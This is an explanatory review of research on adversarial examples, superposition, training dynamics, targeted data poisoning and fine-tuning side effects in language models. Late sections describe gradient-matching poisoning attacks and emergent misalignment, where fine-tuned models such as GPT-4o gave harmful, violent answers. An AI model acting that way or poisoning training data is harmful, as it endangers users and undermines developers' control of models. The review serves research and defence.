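In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued that networks use every pattern that predicts the label, including patterns people can't see. Training rewards only accuracy, so a faint texture is as useful as ears or a tail if it predicts "cat" equally well.

They define a feature as any function f that turns a picture x into a number, scaled so that it has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. For two classes with labels y of 1 and −1:

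- A feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) over the data is positive.
- It is robustly useful if the average of y · f(x + δ) stays positive even when an attacker picks the worst δ within the budget for every picture.
- It is useful but non-robust if the attacker can make that average negative.

Suppose a picture has only two values, each of which serves as a feature. The first averages 1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. The second averages 0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. After scaling, the first feature has a usefulness of 0.71 and the second 0.89, so the second predicts the label better. But a perturbation of length 0.2 can lower the first feature's usefulness to 0.57 and the second's to −0.89. The second feature is therefore non-robust.

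| Values the classifier uses | Clean accuracy | Accuracy after the worst perturbation of length 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| First only | 84% | 79% |
| Second only | 98% | 2% |
| Both, with the most accurate weights | 99% | 9% |

The most accurate classifier gives the second value 40 times the weight of the first. It is fragile because the attacker measures small changes on a different scale from the one on which the data vary. It has not overfitted, and its training data are complete and correctly labelled.

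Ilyas and colleagues analysed similar data, with two bell-shaped classes. They proved that, for a given total variance, the attacker does the least damage when the data vary equally in all directions. They also found that adversarial training makes the classifier behave as if the low-variance directions varied more, so it relies on them less.

### Learning from pictures with the wrong labels

To test whether real networks use such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which, to a person, nearly every label looks wrong:

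1. Train an ordinary network on normal pictures.
2. For each training picture, choose a target class.
3. Add a small perturbation that makes the network assign the picture to the target class.
4. Store the perturbed picture with the target class as its label.
5. Train a new network on these pictures alone, and test it on unaltered pictures with their true labels.

A picture of a dog might be labelled "cat" in the training set but still look like a dog. If adversarial perturbations were meaningless quirks of the first network, the second network could not learn anything about real cats from them.

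The researchers used both random and fixed targets. With random targets, a picture's visible content is unrelated to its new label. With fixed targets, all pictures of one class get the label of the same other class, so all the dogs might become "cats". A network that learned from the visible content would then classify real dogs as "cats" and do worse than guessing on the test.

| Training data | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
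|---|---|---|
| Normal pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Restricted ImageNet groups some of ImageNet's classes into a few broad ones. Guessing would get 10% on CIFAR-10, so the 43.7% is well above chance, even though the visible content of every training picture was paired with the wrong label. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in natural pictures of the target class.

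In another experiment, the researchers changed the training data so that ordinary training would produce a robust network. For each training picture, they took an unrelated picture and adjusted its pixels until an adversarially trained network represented it almost identically to the training picture in its last hidden layer. They gave the adjusted picture the training picture's label. They aimed to preserve the features that the robust network used and leave the rest unrelated to the label.

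A new network trained on these pictures in the ordinary way had good accuracy on both normal and attacked test pictures. When the researchers used an ordinary network to build the data instead, the new network was accurate but had almost no robustness. Both results held when the new network had a different architecture, so the pictures did not just encode the first network's weights. Training was ordinary in both cases, so the difference in robustness came from the data.

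### Bugs or features

Several researchers replied on Distill, in an exchange introduced by *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019). In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) objected that some adversarial examples contain no useful features, and gave a method for constructing them. He described these examples as aberrations of the classifier rather than properties of the data. They fool the network they were made for but don't transfer to others, and a new network trained on them doesn't learn to classify normal pictures.

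Ilyas and colleagues accepted this result. They replied that they had never ruled out other causes, and that useful non-robust features are enough to keep networks vulnerable unless training discourages their use. This claim is narrower than their paper's title suggests. The relabelled data show that ordinary attacks largely exploit useful patterns, but a network without any useful non-robust features could still have adversarial examples like Nakkiran's.

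A second objection was that the new network might have learned from faint traces of robust features in the perturbations, such as a barely visible outline of a cat. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, estimated that such traces could account for at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy with random targets. They are less likely to explain the accuracy with fixed targets, where faint traces of the new class compete with the full visible content of the old one.

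The formal definition also has a gap, which Goh (2019) pointed out in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*. If a robust feature that predicts the label is combined with an unrelated pattern that is easy to change, the sum still predicts the label, but a small perturbation can reverse it. The sum therefore counts as a useful non-robust feature, even though the attacker changes only the irrelevant pattern. Ilyas and colleagues answered that a network trained on such perturbations could not have classified normal pictures, so their experiment supports a stronger claim than their definition does. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, they also credited the commenters with making some useful non-robust features visible.

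### Brittle patterns that mislead on ordinary pictures

A non-robust feature predicts the label on average, so it must sometimes point to the wrong class. In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for unaltered pictures on which this happens. They compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one on ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures. Only the ordinary network was right on 5,002 pictures, and only the robust network was right on 2,140, or 4.3%. The researchers call these 2,140 pictures jammed because they think non-robust features misled the ordinary network. With other architectures and attack budgets, the share of jammed pictures ranged from about 3% to 5%.

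They then used a filter to remove fine detail from the pictures. At one setting, the ordinary network's accuracy on the jammed pictures rose from 0% to 31.8%, but its accuracy on the pictures that both networks had classified correctly fell from 100% to 85.1%. Next, they transferred the fine detail of jammed pictures onto pictures that both networks had classified correctly. The wrong label carried over in only 0.17% of cases, so the detail seems to mislead the network only in combination with the rest of its original picture.

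The comparison does not establish that non-robust features caused the errors. Any two networks disagree on some pictures, so a second ordinary network would also get some right that the first gets wrong. And because accuracy on the jammed pictures starts at 0%, changing them cannot lower it. Cropping 2% from the edges, which isn't aimed at fine detail, moved 738 of the 2,140 pictures out of the jammed group and 873 others into it, though the robust network may have failed on some of the 738.

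Zhang and colleagues interpret this turnover as a sign that the failures depend on the combination of network and data, since different architectures also had mostly different jammed pictures. The turnover could also have a simpler explanation, which is that many photographs lie close to a decision boundary and small changes move them back and forth across it. Comparing pairs of ordinary networks in the same way would show how much of the turnover remains for non-robust features to explain.

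### How overlapping features imitate an absent one

The relabelled-data experiment shows that perturbations contain useful patterns, but it does not show how a network's internal layers turn those patterns into a wrong answer. One proposed mechanism is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions.

Here a feature is a direction in the space of a layer's outputs. If feature i has direction vᵢ and strength aᵢ, the state of the layer is the sum of all the aᵢvᵢ. When each direction has length 1, projecting this state onto direction vⱼ gives

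aⱼ + the sum, over all other features i, of aᵢ(vᵢ · vⱼ)

The first term is the strength of feature j. The rest is interference from the features that overlap with it. A layer with n dimensions has room for only n perpendicular directions, so if it stores more than n features, some must overlap. The overlap usually does little harm because few features are active in any one picture.

Suppose a layer has 51 dimensions and stores 101 features. One feature, the target, is the only one on the first axis. Each of the other 50 axes holds two features that point in nearly opposite directions. All 100 of these tilt slightly towards the target, so each has an overlap of 0.1 with it.

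In a normal picture, three of the 100 features might be active with strength 1. They produce a target reading of 0.3 although the target is absent, and the network can filter this out by ignoring readings below 0.5. If an attacker instead raises each of the 100 features by 0.1, each adds 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 to the target reading, which reaches 1.0. The parts of the paired features perpendicular to the target's direction cancel exactly, so the layer is in the same state as if the target alone were present at full strength, and later layers produce the same output.

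Changes with random signs would mostly cancel, as with pixels in the linear account, and the reading would typically move by only 0.1. If the features were perpendicular, the attacker's changes would not affect the target reading.

### Experiments on superposition

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, first tested the idea in toy networks trained to compress 100 input features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. Such a network stores more features when each is rarely active, because overlapping features then seldom interfere with each other. They trained 30 networks on data that varied in how often features were active, then attacked them with perturbations a tenth as long as the average input, chosen to make the reconstruction as bad as possible.

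Networks that stored more features per dimension were generally more vulnerable, although vulnerability dipped where the features settled into opposite pairs. The experiment varied superposition by changing how often features were active, which also changed the data. Gorton and Lewis argue that the change in the data should have made networks with more superposition look safer, so it could not have produced the trend.

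Gorton and Lewis also tested the reverse effect by using adversarial training to make the toy networks less vulnerable, and this reduced their superposition. In one comparison, the average overlap between features was about twice as large in an ordinary network as in a robust one. But many of the robust networks resisted attacks better than expected from their amount of superposition, so the amount alone doesn't determine vulnerability. Gorton and Lewis suspect that the arrangement of the overlaps matters too.

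For real networks, the evidence covers only how adversarial training affects superposition, not how superposition affects robustness. Researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the layers of ResNet18 networks that had gone through adversarial training with different budgets. A sparse autoencoder tries to rebuild a layer's output from a small number of active features. It should do worse when more features overlap, so its error is an indirect measure of superposition.

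The error in rebuilding a network's outputs was smaller for more robust networks. This could be because they have less superposition, or because adversarial training makes a network discard fine detail. Outputs that vary in fewer ways are easier to rebuild whether or not their features overlap. Gorton and Lewis could think of only the first explanation. Their experiment varied robustness. Nobody reduced superposition in the ResNet18 to test whether that made it harder to fool, and Gorton and Lewis note that they had no method for doing so.

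They also counted the active features in ResNet18 while it processed attacked pictures. In the last stage, PGD raised the average from 126 to 351, as one would expect if attacks work by raising many features a little. FGSM raised it only to 128. These counts show only a correlation, and an unusual picture might activate more features for reasons unrelated to interference.

A cleaner intervention keeps the data fixed and changes the number of dimensions. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) gave linear networks a task in which each input value counts as evidence for one class. The class with the most evidence is correct, so the true label of a perturbed input is known exactly. The networks had to pass the evidence through a layer with fewer dimensions than there were classes.

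When the researchers gave this layer as many dimensions as there were classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples at any budget they tried. Adding classes while keeping the layer's size fixed lowered robust accuracy. When they forced one class's direction to stay perpendicular to all the others, attacks that switched the output between the remaining classes did not change that class's inputs. These results show that superposition can cause adversarial examples. The contrast is unusually sharp in this task, though, because a network with enough dimensions can compute the totals exactly and so classify every possible input correctly.

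They also calculated the best perturbation from the overlaps and compared it with the one PGD found. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was between 0.92 and 0.97. The two would agree with or without superposition, because in a linear network the calculated perturbation is the gradient of one class's lead over another, and PGD follows that gradient. The transfer results are more informative. Attacks transferred between networks in 98% of cases when the data forced the networks into the same arrangement of features, and in 5% when the arrangements were free to differ.

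The researchers then tested vision transformers, which process a picture as a grid of patches. They inserted a narrow layer just before the final scores, or logits. For each attack, they used the overlaps between the classes' directions to predict which other classes' logits the perturbation would raise or lower, and correlated the prediction with the actual effect. The CIFAR-10 results were as follows.

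| Dimensions of the narrow layer | Clean accuracy | Average overlap between classes | Correlation of predicted and actual effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 58.7% | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 79.0% | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 87.4% | 0.23 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 89.3% | 0.12 | 0.16 |

For CIFAR-100, the correlation fell from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100. Stronger weight decay had a similar effect to narrowing the layer. In a transformer without a narrow layer, it reduced the number of dimensions effectively used from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

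The experiments varied the layer's width and the weight decay, but they measured the pattern of the attack, not how small a perturbation could succeed. Part of the correlation follows from arithmetic. If only two numbers determine ten logits, the logits can't move independently, so a push from "truck" to "car" must move the others in a pattern that depends on the overlaps. Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples, not that it is necessary, and they expect it to matter most in networks with little spare capacity.

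### A network that reads only part of the difference

Gao, Lu and colleagues (2024) explain the weakness by comparing networks with a classifier they treat as optimal for the same data, which gives each input the label of the nearest known example. In *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility in neural network classifiers*, they show that a network can have only about 1/√d of this classifier's robustness, where d is the number of input values. For a picture of 784 pixels, that would be one twenty-eighth.

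The main theorem uses artificial data. Each input is a sum of d random vectors a₁, …, a_d, each about √d long, with every vector either added or subtracted, which gives 2ᵈ inputs. The label depends only on whether a_d is added or subtracted. With high probability, any two inputs from different classes are at least a fixed multiple of √d apart, so the nearest-example rule tolerates perturbations whose length grows with √d.

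Suppose that a linear network outputs exactly 1 for every input in one class and −1 for every input in the other. Its output can't depend on the signs of the first d − 1 directions, so its weights must lie along the one direction perpendicular to all of them. The component of a_d along that direction is a single normally distributed random number, usually smaller than 1 in magnitude, although a_d itself is about √d long. The network's output depends only on this component, so a perturbation that cancels it brings the input to the decision boundary, however large d is. Gao and colleagues call this feature compression.

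The theorem requires outputs of exactly 1 and −1 and covers only linear networks. The researchers extend it to nonlinear networks by considering a small neighbourhood where the network is nearly linear. To get the factor of √d there, they assume that the network's gradients are random and independent of the difference between the classes, an assumption that should be partly false after training.

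Over longer distances, the researchers use the angle θ between the input gradient and the straight line to the nearest example of another class. If the gradient has about the same length everywhere, an attacker who follows it needs to go only about cos θ times as far as one who follows the straight line. The next table gives the length of the perturbation that fooled the network as a fraction of the length the optimal classifier would tolerate. For the linear networks, they derived the actual fraction from the trained weights. For photographs, they took the optimum to be half the distance between two pictures of different classes.

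| Test | 1/√d | Fraction according to the theory | Actual fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 linear networks, 12 input values | 0.29 | 0.33 on average | 0.36 on average |
| ReLU network, 17 input values | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Five MNIST pictures of a 7 | 0.036 | 0.28 to 0.80 | 0.25 to 0.82 |
| Four ImageNet photographs of a dog | below 0.003 | 0.03 to 0.08 | 0.06 to 0.08 |

The theory's fractions match the measured ones fairly well, but this match does not test the 1/√d claim for realistic pictures. On MNIST and ImageNet, the measured fractions are roughly 7 to 30 times 1/√d. The attacks may not have found the smallest perturbations, so the true fractions could be lower. The samples are also tiny, and for one of the five digits the theory predicted 0.35 but the measured fraction was 0.82.

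The average in the linear test covers only 18 of the 50 networks the researchers trained. Twenty of the 50 classified every training input correctly, and 18 of those had weights that pointed roughly in the direction the theorem predicts. In one network whose weights pointed elsewhere, the predicted fraction was 0.07 but the actual fraction was 0.78. Training can therefore find a much more robust solution than the one in the theorem, even on the theorem's own data.

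For the ImageNet photographs, the angle alone doesn't explain the result. If the gradient's length were constant, the average angles for three of the four would give fractions below 0.01, but the attacks needed about ten times as much or more. The theory comes close only because it also accounts for how the gradient's length changes along the line. This weakens Gao and colleagues' claim that the gradient's angle matters more than its length.

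The idea that compression causes fragility predates this analysis. *An Information-Theoretic Explanation for the Adversarial Fragility of AI Classifiers* (2019) argued for it in general terms and proposed a defence in which a generative model partly reconstructs the input from the classifier's answer and checks whether the two agree. The idea is also linked to superposition. In *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, Barsbey, Ribeiro and colleagues found that making networks compressible in certain structured ways can give their internal layers a few very sensitive directions, which attackers can exploit.

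### Telling the explanations apart

In all three explanations, a network's answer depends on directions that matter little to a person, and different networks can share the structure of these directions. This would explain why perturbations transfer between networks. The explanations differ on what would have to change to make a network robust.

Gao and colleagues argue that removing non-robust features from the data would not be enough to prevent adversarial examples, because in their view the weakness comes from what the network does with the data. They cite a 2023 paper by Ang Li and three co-authors, in which networks trained on supposedly robust features remained very fragile under stronger attacks. They also suggest that a "non-robust" feature may be a fragment of a robust one, so deleting it would damage the data.

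Their own theorem is an example. The fragment that the linear network uses predicts the label perfectly, and a small change can reverse it, so it fits Ilyas and colleagues' definition. But it is also part of a_d, a difference between the classes that is about √d long. Both descriptions of the classifier are correct, and they differ only in whether they attribute the problem to the data or the network.

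The superposition account predicts that the same data can yield a fragile or a robust network depending on how many dimensions its layers have. Stevinson and colleagues confirmed this in their artificial task. By contrast, a wide network should be just as likely as a narrow one to learn a brittle pattern in the data. The linear networks of Gao and colleagues were fragile even with 3,000 hidden units for 12 input values and two classes, so a network can be fragile without a shortage of dimensions.

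Each group has mostly varied the factor it considers important. An experiment that varied both factors together would use artificial pictures whose true label is known after any change. All the datasets would contain a robust pattern that predicts the label, and half would also contain a brittle one. Researchers would train some networks with narrow layers and some with wide layers on each dataset. They would then measure the smallest perturbation that fools each network, as a fraction of the perturbation the best possible classifier could tolerate.

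If non-robust features are the main cause, the fraction should drop whenever the brittle pattern is present, regardless of the network's width. If superposition is the main cause, the fraction should drop in the narrow networks, regardless of the data. If feature compression is the main cause, the fraction should be low wherever the gradient points away from the difference between the classes, even in a wide network without the brittle pattern, and it should shrink as the number of pixels grows.

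Repeating the relabelled-data test on the same networks would add a second check. A new network should be able to learn from perturbations that use a brittle pattern in the data, but it should learn much less from those that exploit how one network's features overlap, unless its own features overlap in the same way.

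## How training on one input changes the output on another

A training step on one input changes the network's parameters, so it can also change the network's output on distant inputs. These are effects of training, not adversarial examples, because the distant inputs themselves stay the same.

### The effect of one training step

Let f(x) be one output of a network, such as a logit, and let ∇f(x) be its parameter gradient, the list of rates at which f(x) changes as each parameter changes. One step of gradient descent on the loss L at the input x changes the parameters w to

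w⁺ = w − η · (∂L/∂f) · ∇f(x)

Here η is the step size and ∂L/∂f is the rate at which the loss at x changes with the output. For the squared-error loss ½(f − y)², this rate is f(x) − y, so the update is larger when the output is further from its target y.

The output at another input x′ depends on the same parameters. If the step is small, we can estimate the change there by multiplying each parameter's change by the rate at which f(x′) responds to it, and adding up the results:

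change in f(x′) ≈ −η · (∂L/∂f) · ⟨∇f(x′), ∇f(x)⟩

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which multiplies matching entries of two lists and adds the products. This last factor is the neural tangent kernel. Jacot and colleagues introduced it in 2018 for randomly initialised networks with infinitely many units. *The Local Elasticity of Neural Networks* (He and Su, 2019) used it to describe how training at one input affects another. The factors before it are the same for every x′, so the kernel alone determines which outputs move most. The output at x′ moves in the same direction as the output at x if the kernel is positive, and in the opposite direction if it is negative.

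The distance between x and x′ doesn't appear in the formula. It matters only through its effect on the two parameter gradients, which becomes clearer if we rewrite the kernel as

½ (‖∇f(x)‖² + ‖∇f(x′)‖² − ‖∇f(x) − ∇f(x′)‖²)

If all parameter gradients had the same length, a training step on an input x would change the output on another input less the more that input's gradient differed from the gradient at x. But two pictures with very different pixels can have similar parameter gradients.

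In the four-pixel classifier, A's logit is a weighted sum of the pixels, so its gradient with respect to A's weights is the picture itself. The kernel of x = (0.6, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) with itself is 1.11, and with the distant picture (1, 0.5, 0, 0.9) it is 1.30. A gradient step on A's weights that raises A's logit at x by 0.3 therefore raises it at the distant picture by 0.3 × 1.30/1.11 ≈ 0.35, from 2.0 to 2.35. B's logit there is 2.3, so the label switches from B to A.

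### Linear and ReLU networks compared

He and Su worked out the kernel for a network with one hidden layer, in which training changes only the hidden units' weights. Each unit also has an adjustable constant, which acts like the weight of an extra input that always equals 1. In a linear network, the change at x′ divided by the change at x is

(x · x′ + 1) / (‖x‖² + 1)

In a very wide ReLU network with random weights, this ratio is multiplied by the share of the units active at x that are also active at x′. The training step doesn't update units that output zero at x, and updating a unit that outputs zero at x′ doesn't change the network's output there.

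The share depends on the angle θ between the two inputs once each has the extra 1 added to it. Random weights are equally likely to point in any direction, so the share is 1 − θ/180°. For x = (1, 0), the formulas give these ratios:

| x′ | Distance from x | Ratio in the linear network | Share of units still active | Ratio in the ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) | 9 | 5.5 | 0.78 | 4.3 |
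| (−1, 0) | 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| (−10, 0) | 11 | −4.5 | 0.28 | −1.3 |

A training step that raises the ReLU network's output at x by 0.1 raises it by about 0.43 at (10, 0), which is a distance of 9 from x. The output doesn't change at (−1, 0), which is only a distance of 2 from x. The effect is larger at (10, 0) because the change in each weight is multiplied by a larger input. ReLU units weaken the effect at both (10, 0) and (−10, 0), but much more at (−10, 0), where most of the units that the step updated are inactive.

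### Local elasticity

When inputs have similar lengths, ReLU units can make the effect of a training step more local. He and Su call a network locally elastic if a training step at one input changes the outputs at similar inputs more than at dissimilar ones, and the effect fades gradually as similarity falls.

They first tested this on two classes of points on two closed curves that wind around a ring in three dimensions. During training, they correlated the distance between two points along their curve with the relative change, which is the size of the change in output at the second point divided by its size at the trained one. The correlation was −0.97 for ReLU networks and −0.48 for linear ones. For points on two nested folded boxes, it was −0.92 for ReLU networks and −0.14 for linear ones.

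The formulas suggest why the linear networks did worse. In a linear network, two points on opposite sides of the ring, (8, 0, 1) and (−8, 0, 1), have a ratio of −0.94, so training on one changes the output at the other by almost as much, in the opposite direction. The ratio is only 0.03 for a point a quarter of the way round, so the effect fades with distance and then returns. In a wide random ReLU network, the ratio for the opposite point is only −0.10.

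Training on one point also changed the ReLU networks' output elsewhere. On average, the output at a point on the ring changed 0.44 times as much as the output at the trained point, compared with 0.68 times for the linear networks.

The evidence from photographs is mixed. He and Su took a ResNet-152 already trained on ImageNet and updated it on a picture of a tabby cat. They measured the change in its predictions for other pictures with the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows the more they differ. The divergence was 0.03 for a picture of a tiger cat and 0.002 for one of a warplane, although the warplane picture was closer to the tabby in pixel values (a distance of 511, compared with 854). In this case, the size of the change depended on what the network had learned and had little to do with pixel distance.

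They repeated the test with 50 tabby cats, 25 tiger cats and 25 warplanes. In a rank test, predictions changed significantly more for the tiger cats than for the warplanes (p = 0.0007). But the average relative change they report was higher for the warplanes (6.6) than for the tiger cats (4.4), and the paper doesn't explain the conflict. Relative change is divided by the change in the prediction for the tabby used in training, so a few steps that hardly changed that prediction could have dominated the averages. Both averages are well above 1, so on this measure predictions changed more for the other pictures than for the one used in training.

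He and Su also used the size of these effects to sort unlabelled pictures into two classes, a task where guessing would get 50%. If training steps are local, a step on a 5 should affect other 5s more than 9s. Using relative change as the measure, a two-layer network sorted 5s from 9s with 89.3% accuracy, while a standard clustering method applied to the pixels got 56.3%. For 3s and 5s, however, the network got 50.3% and the clustering method got 69.0%. On six pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, accuracy ranged from 50.2% to 63.0%. A three-layer ResNet didn't seem to be locally elastic.

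The sorting worked better when the network started from trained weights than from random ones, so local elasticity seems to be partly learned. *Dynamics of Local Elasticity During Training of Neural Nets* (2021) found that local elasticity appears early in training, long before accuracy stops improving. The paper defined it differently, using changes in the predicted class probabilities, so its results don't directly confirm the earlier ones.

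*Neurashed* (Su, 2021) extends relative change to networks with many classes by comparing the changes in all the logits at once. Su applied this measure to a trained VGG-19 and pictures of brown bears, leopards and tigers. He explains that similar inputs activate many of the same internal features, so a training step that strengthens the features of a leopard also strengthens many features of a tiger. The step affects a brown bear less because it shares fewer features with the leopard. This explanation matches the role of shared active units in the ReLU formula, but Su presents it as a simplified model of training. There is no general theory of when a network is locally elastic, and He and Su expect cases in which the effect doesn't shrink steadily as inputs become less similar.

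### Small changes to the training data

The kernel formula describes one small step. A full training run adds up many steps, and the kernel changes between them because the parameter gradients depend on the parameters. Small changes to the training data can therefore greatly shift the final decision boundary.

*Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2020) showed this with 10,000 artificial points in 100 dimensions. A network could separate the two classes along either of two perpendicular directions. Along the first, one class lay at ε and the other at −ε. Along the second, the classes alternated, with neighbouring groups 10 units apart. The other 98 directions contained only random noise.

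When ε was below 0.2, the network used the alternating groups to separate the classes and was almost invariant along the first direction, so changes in that direction hardly affected its output. When ε rose above 0.5, the network abruptly switched to using the first direction, and its output no longer depended on the second. Moving the training points by a few tenths of a unit in one direction had made the network invariant in a perpendicular direction. Test accuracy was 100% before and after the switch, so it did not reveal that the boundary had changed.

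The switch also left the network easier to fool. A boundary midway between two alternating groups is 5 units from each, but a flat boundary that separates points at 0.5 from points at −0.5 can be only about half a unit away. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues suspect that training tends to produce boundaries that allow straight lines between points of the same class. The result didn't depend on the random seed, and penalising large weights didn't make the network use the first direction at smaller values of ε.

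They found similar effects in photographs. A network trained on CIFAR-10 had nearby boundaries in directions that change fine detail. After a few more passes of training on copies of the pictures with the fine detail removed, the network became invariant in those directions. Training only on the filtered pictures lowered accuracy on the originals by about 3 percentage points. The researchers concluded that a boundary lasts only as long as the training data contain the features that support it. Adversarial training also affected directions perpendicular to its perturbations. On CIFAR-10, the perturbations contained hardly any fine detail, but the distance to the boundary grew most in the fine-detail directions.

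To see how far a change spreads from the altered pictures, the researchers moved 100 CIFAR-10 training pictures to the other side of a network's boundary, kept their labels, and continued training. The boundary was then much farther from those 100 pictures in the directions they had been moved. It changed much less near 1,000 unaltered training pictures, and test accuracy stayed at 90%. Local elasticity would predict this, although the experiment measured distances to the boundary, not changes in the outputs.

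### Targeted data poisoning

An attacker who can alter some of the training data can use these effects deliberately. *SAGE* (2026) distinguishes poisoning, which takes place during training, from evasion attacks, which alter the input at test time and leave the model unchanged. Adversarial examples are evasion attacks. In targeted poisoning, the attacker tries to make the trained network misclassify one particular picture without changing the network's other answers. The attacker doesn't alter that picture, and it need not appear in the training data.

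The kernel formula helps explain how this can work. In an attack called gradient matching, the poisoned training pictures look normal and keep their correct labels, but their parameter gradients resemble the gradient that would teach the network the wrong label for the target. Training on them therefore pushes the network's output on the target towards that label.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, measured how often gradient matching succeeds on CIFAR-10. The attacker knew the training data, architecture and training procedure, and could alter 1% of the training pictures. The researchers targeted 100 test pictures of planes, tried each of the nine wrong labels, and repeated every attack on eight randomly initialised networks. The attack succeeded in 78.94% of attempts. It worked all eight times for 58.67% of the combinations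 of picture and wrong label, but less than 40% of the time for 17.44% of them.

Pictures that ordinary networks consistently classify correctly were much harder to target. Xu and colleagues trained 100 networks on clean data and recorded how often they classified each test picture correctly during training. For planes, attacks succeeded 47.28% of the time on the 50 most consistently correct pictures and 93.83% on the 50 least consistent. Clean networks already misclassify some pictures in the second group most of the time, so some of those attacks may need little poisoning to succeed. With a poisoning budget of 0.1% instead of 1%, the success rates for dogs were 26.3% on the most consistent pictures and 66.2% on the least consistent.

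They also estimated how difficult an attack would be without carrying it out. Starting from a clean network, they found the smallest single gradient step on the target picture that would give it the wrong label. For ships, the average step was 0.119 for the hardest wrong label to produce, where 67% of attacks succeeded, and 0.085 for the easiest, where 93% did. For horses, the easier label needed the larger step. The step size is therefore only a rough guide to difficulty, perhaps because an attacker can change the network's output on the target only by training it on other pictures.

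Poisoning can also affect a whole class without a noticeable drop in overall accuracy. In *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), changing the labels of 48 training examples, or 0.5% of the data, made an acoustic vehicle classifier label 95.7% of trucks as cars. Overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. Trucks made up only about 3% of the examples, so misclassifying all of them could lower overall accuracy by no more than about 3 percentage points. The 48 examples were roughly one in six of the training examples of trucks, so the attack changed a much larger share of that class than of the whole dataset. It trained the classifier on mislabelled trucks and then tested it on other trucks, so it could succeed without affecting dissimilar inputs.

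### Updating facts in language models

Developers sometimes want to change one fact in a language model without changing anything else. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, tested how well fine-tuning, a short period of further training, does this. They fine-tuned with LoRA, which keeps the original parameters fixed and trains a small number of added ones.

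The researchers built a network of 432,562 verified facts, in which two facts are linked if they mention the same person, place or thing. They trained a model to give a false answer to one question, such as that Lyon is the capital of France. The training set contained 150 questions and answers about the false answer, along with 500 about other matters to protect the rest of the model's knowledge. They then tested the model on questions it had previously answered correctly, about facts one to five links away from the changed one.

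Across four models, 36% of these answers became wrong. The rate ranged from 21% for Gemma-4-31B-it to 52% for Qwen3.5-9B. Answers about things that many other facts refer to were more likely to change. Confusion between similar names explained very little of the error. Pairs of very similar names made up less than 1% of the tests, and the overall correlation between name similarity and error was 0.05.

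In a separate experiment on Qwen3.5-9B, the error rate was 93.9% for facts one link away, 79.6% at two links and 74.6% at five. It fell only slightly between two and five links. This may be because shared internal features connect facts that seem unrelated, or because the training damaged the model in general, which would also produce similar error rates at every distance.

Zhang and colleagues checked each updated model for general damage with 50 unrelated questions, but the paper doesn't report the scores, so we can't tell how much of the 36% comes from the particular fact that changed. Repeating the training with the true answer instead of the false one would be a more direct control. The rates also depend heavily on the setup. Qwen3.5-9B averaged 52% in the main analysis and 80% in the separate experiment.

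The damage shrank when training also penalised changes to the model's answers on a small set of other facts. In the separate experiment, the average error rate fell from 79.8% to 68.0% when this set contained 100 widely connected facts, and to 74.7% when it contained 100 randomly chosen ones. Protecting the answers in the set therefore also protected some answers outside it, as one would expect if they depend on many of the same parameters.

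Other methods, known as model editing, try to change only the parts of a model that store a given fact. *COMPKE* (2025) cites seven papers that document side effects of such edits on unrelated facts or on reasoning. The amount of editing seems to matter. In *KnowledgeSmith* (2025), a small Llama model edited with 1 or 10 biology examples had about 44% accuracy outside biology, but only 23% when edited with 100. Editing with physics examples caused a similar drop outside physics, while accuracy outside the edited domain stayed near 44% for history and economics. The physics edits also reduced accuracy on physics to 0%, which looks more like general damage than a side effect of a successful edit.

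### Narrow training that changes unrelated answers

Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow task can change its behaviour broadly. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that after they fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, it gave harmful answers to some questions unrelated to programming, including violent suggestions for making money quickly. They called this emergent misalignment. Later work produced it by training on bad advice, and even on data in which every example looked harmless on its own.

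*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. The comparison with the original model shows that the answers changed during fine-tuning, but not whether the risky content was responsible or whether any fine-tuning on financial questions would have done the same.

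In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained a control model on the same prompts with good answers. They excluded test questions from the same domain as the training data, so that a model trained on insecure code, for example, would not count as broadly misaligned for writing malware. The control models showed almost no increase in misaligned behaviour. Since the prompts and the training procedure were the same, the bad answers must have caused the effect.

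Domingues and colleagues also explain why rates from different papers are hard to compare. Another language model usually grades the answers, and the result depends on the grader, the threshold and the questions. Many tests use fewer than about 50 questions. A model that has become less capable can also look misaligned. The team's own test uses 3,202 items, distinguishes eight kinds of bad behaviour, and measures capability and coherence separately. Models with nearly the same overall rate behaved badly in different ways. But the team trained each model only once on each dataset, so differences between individual models may partly reflect chance.

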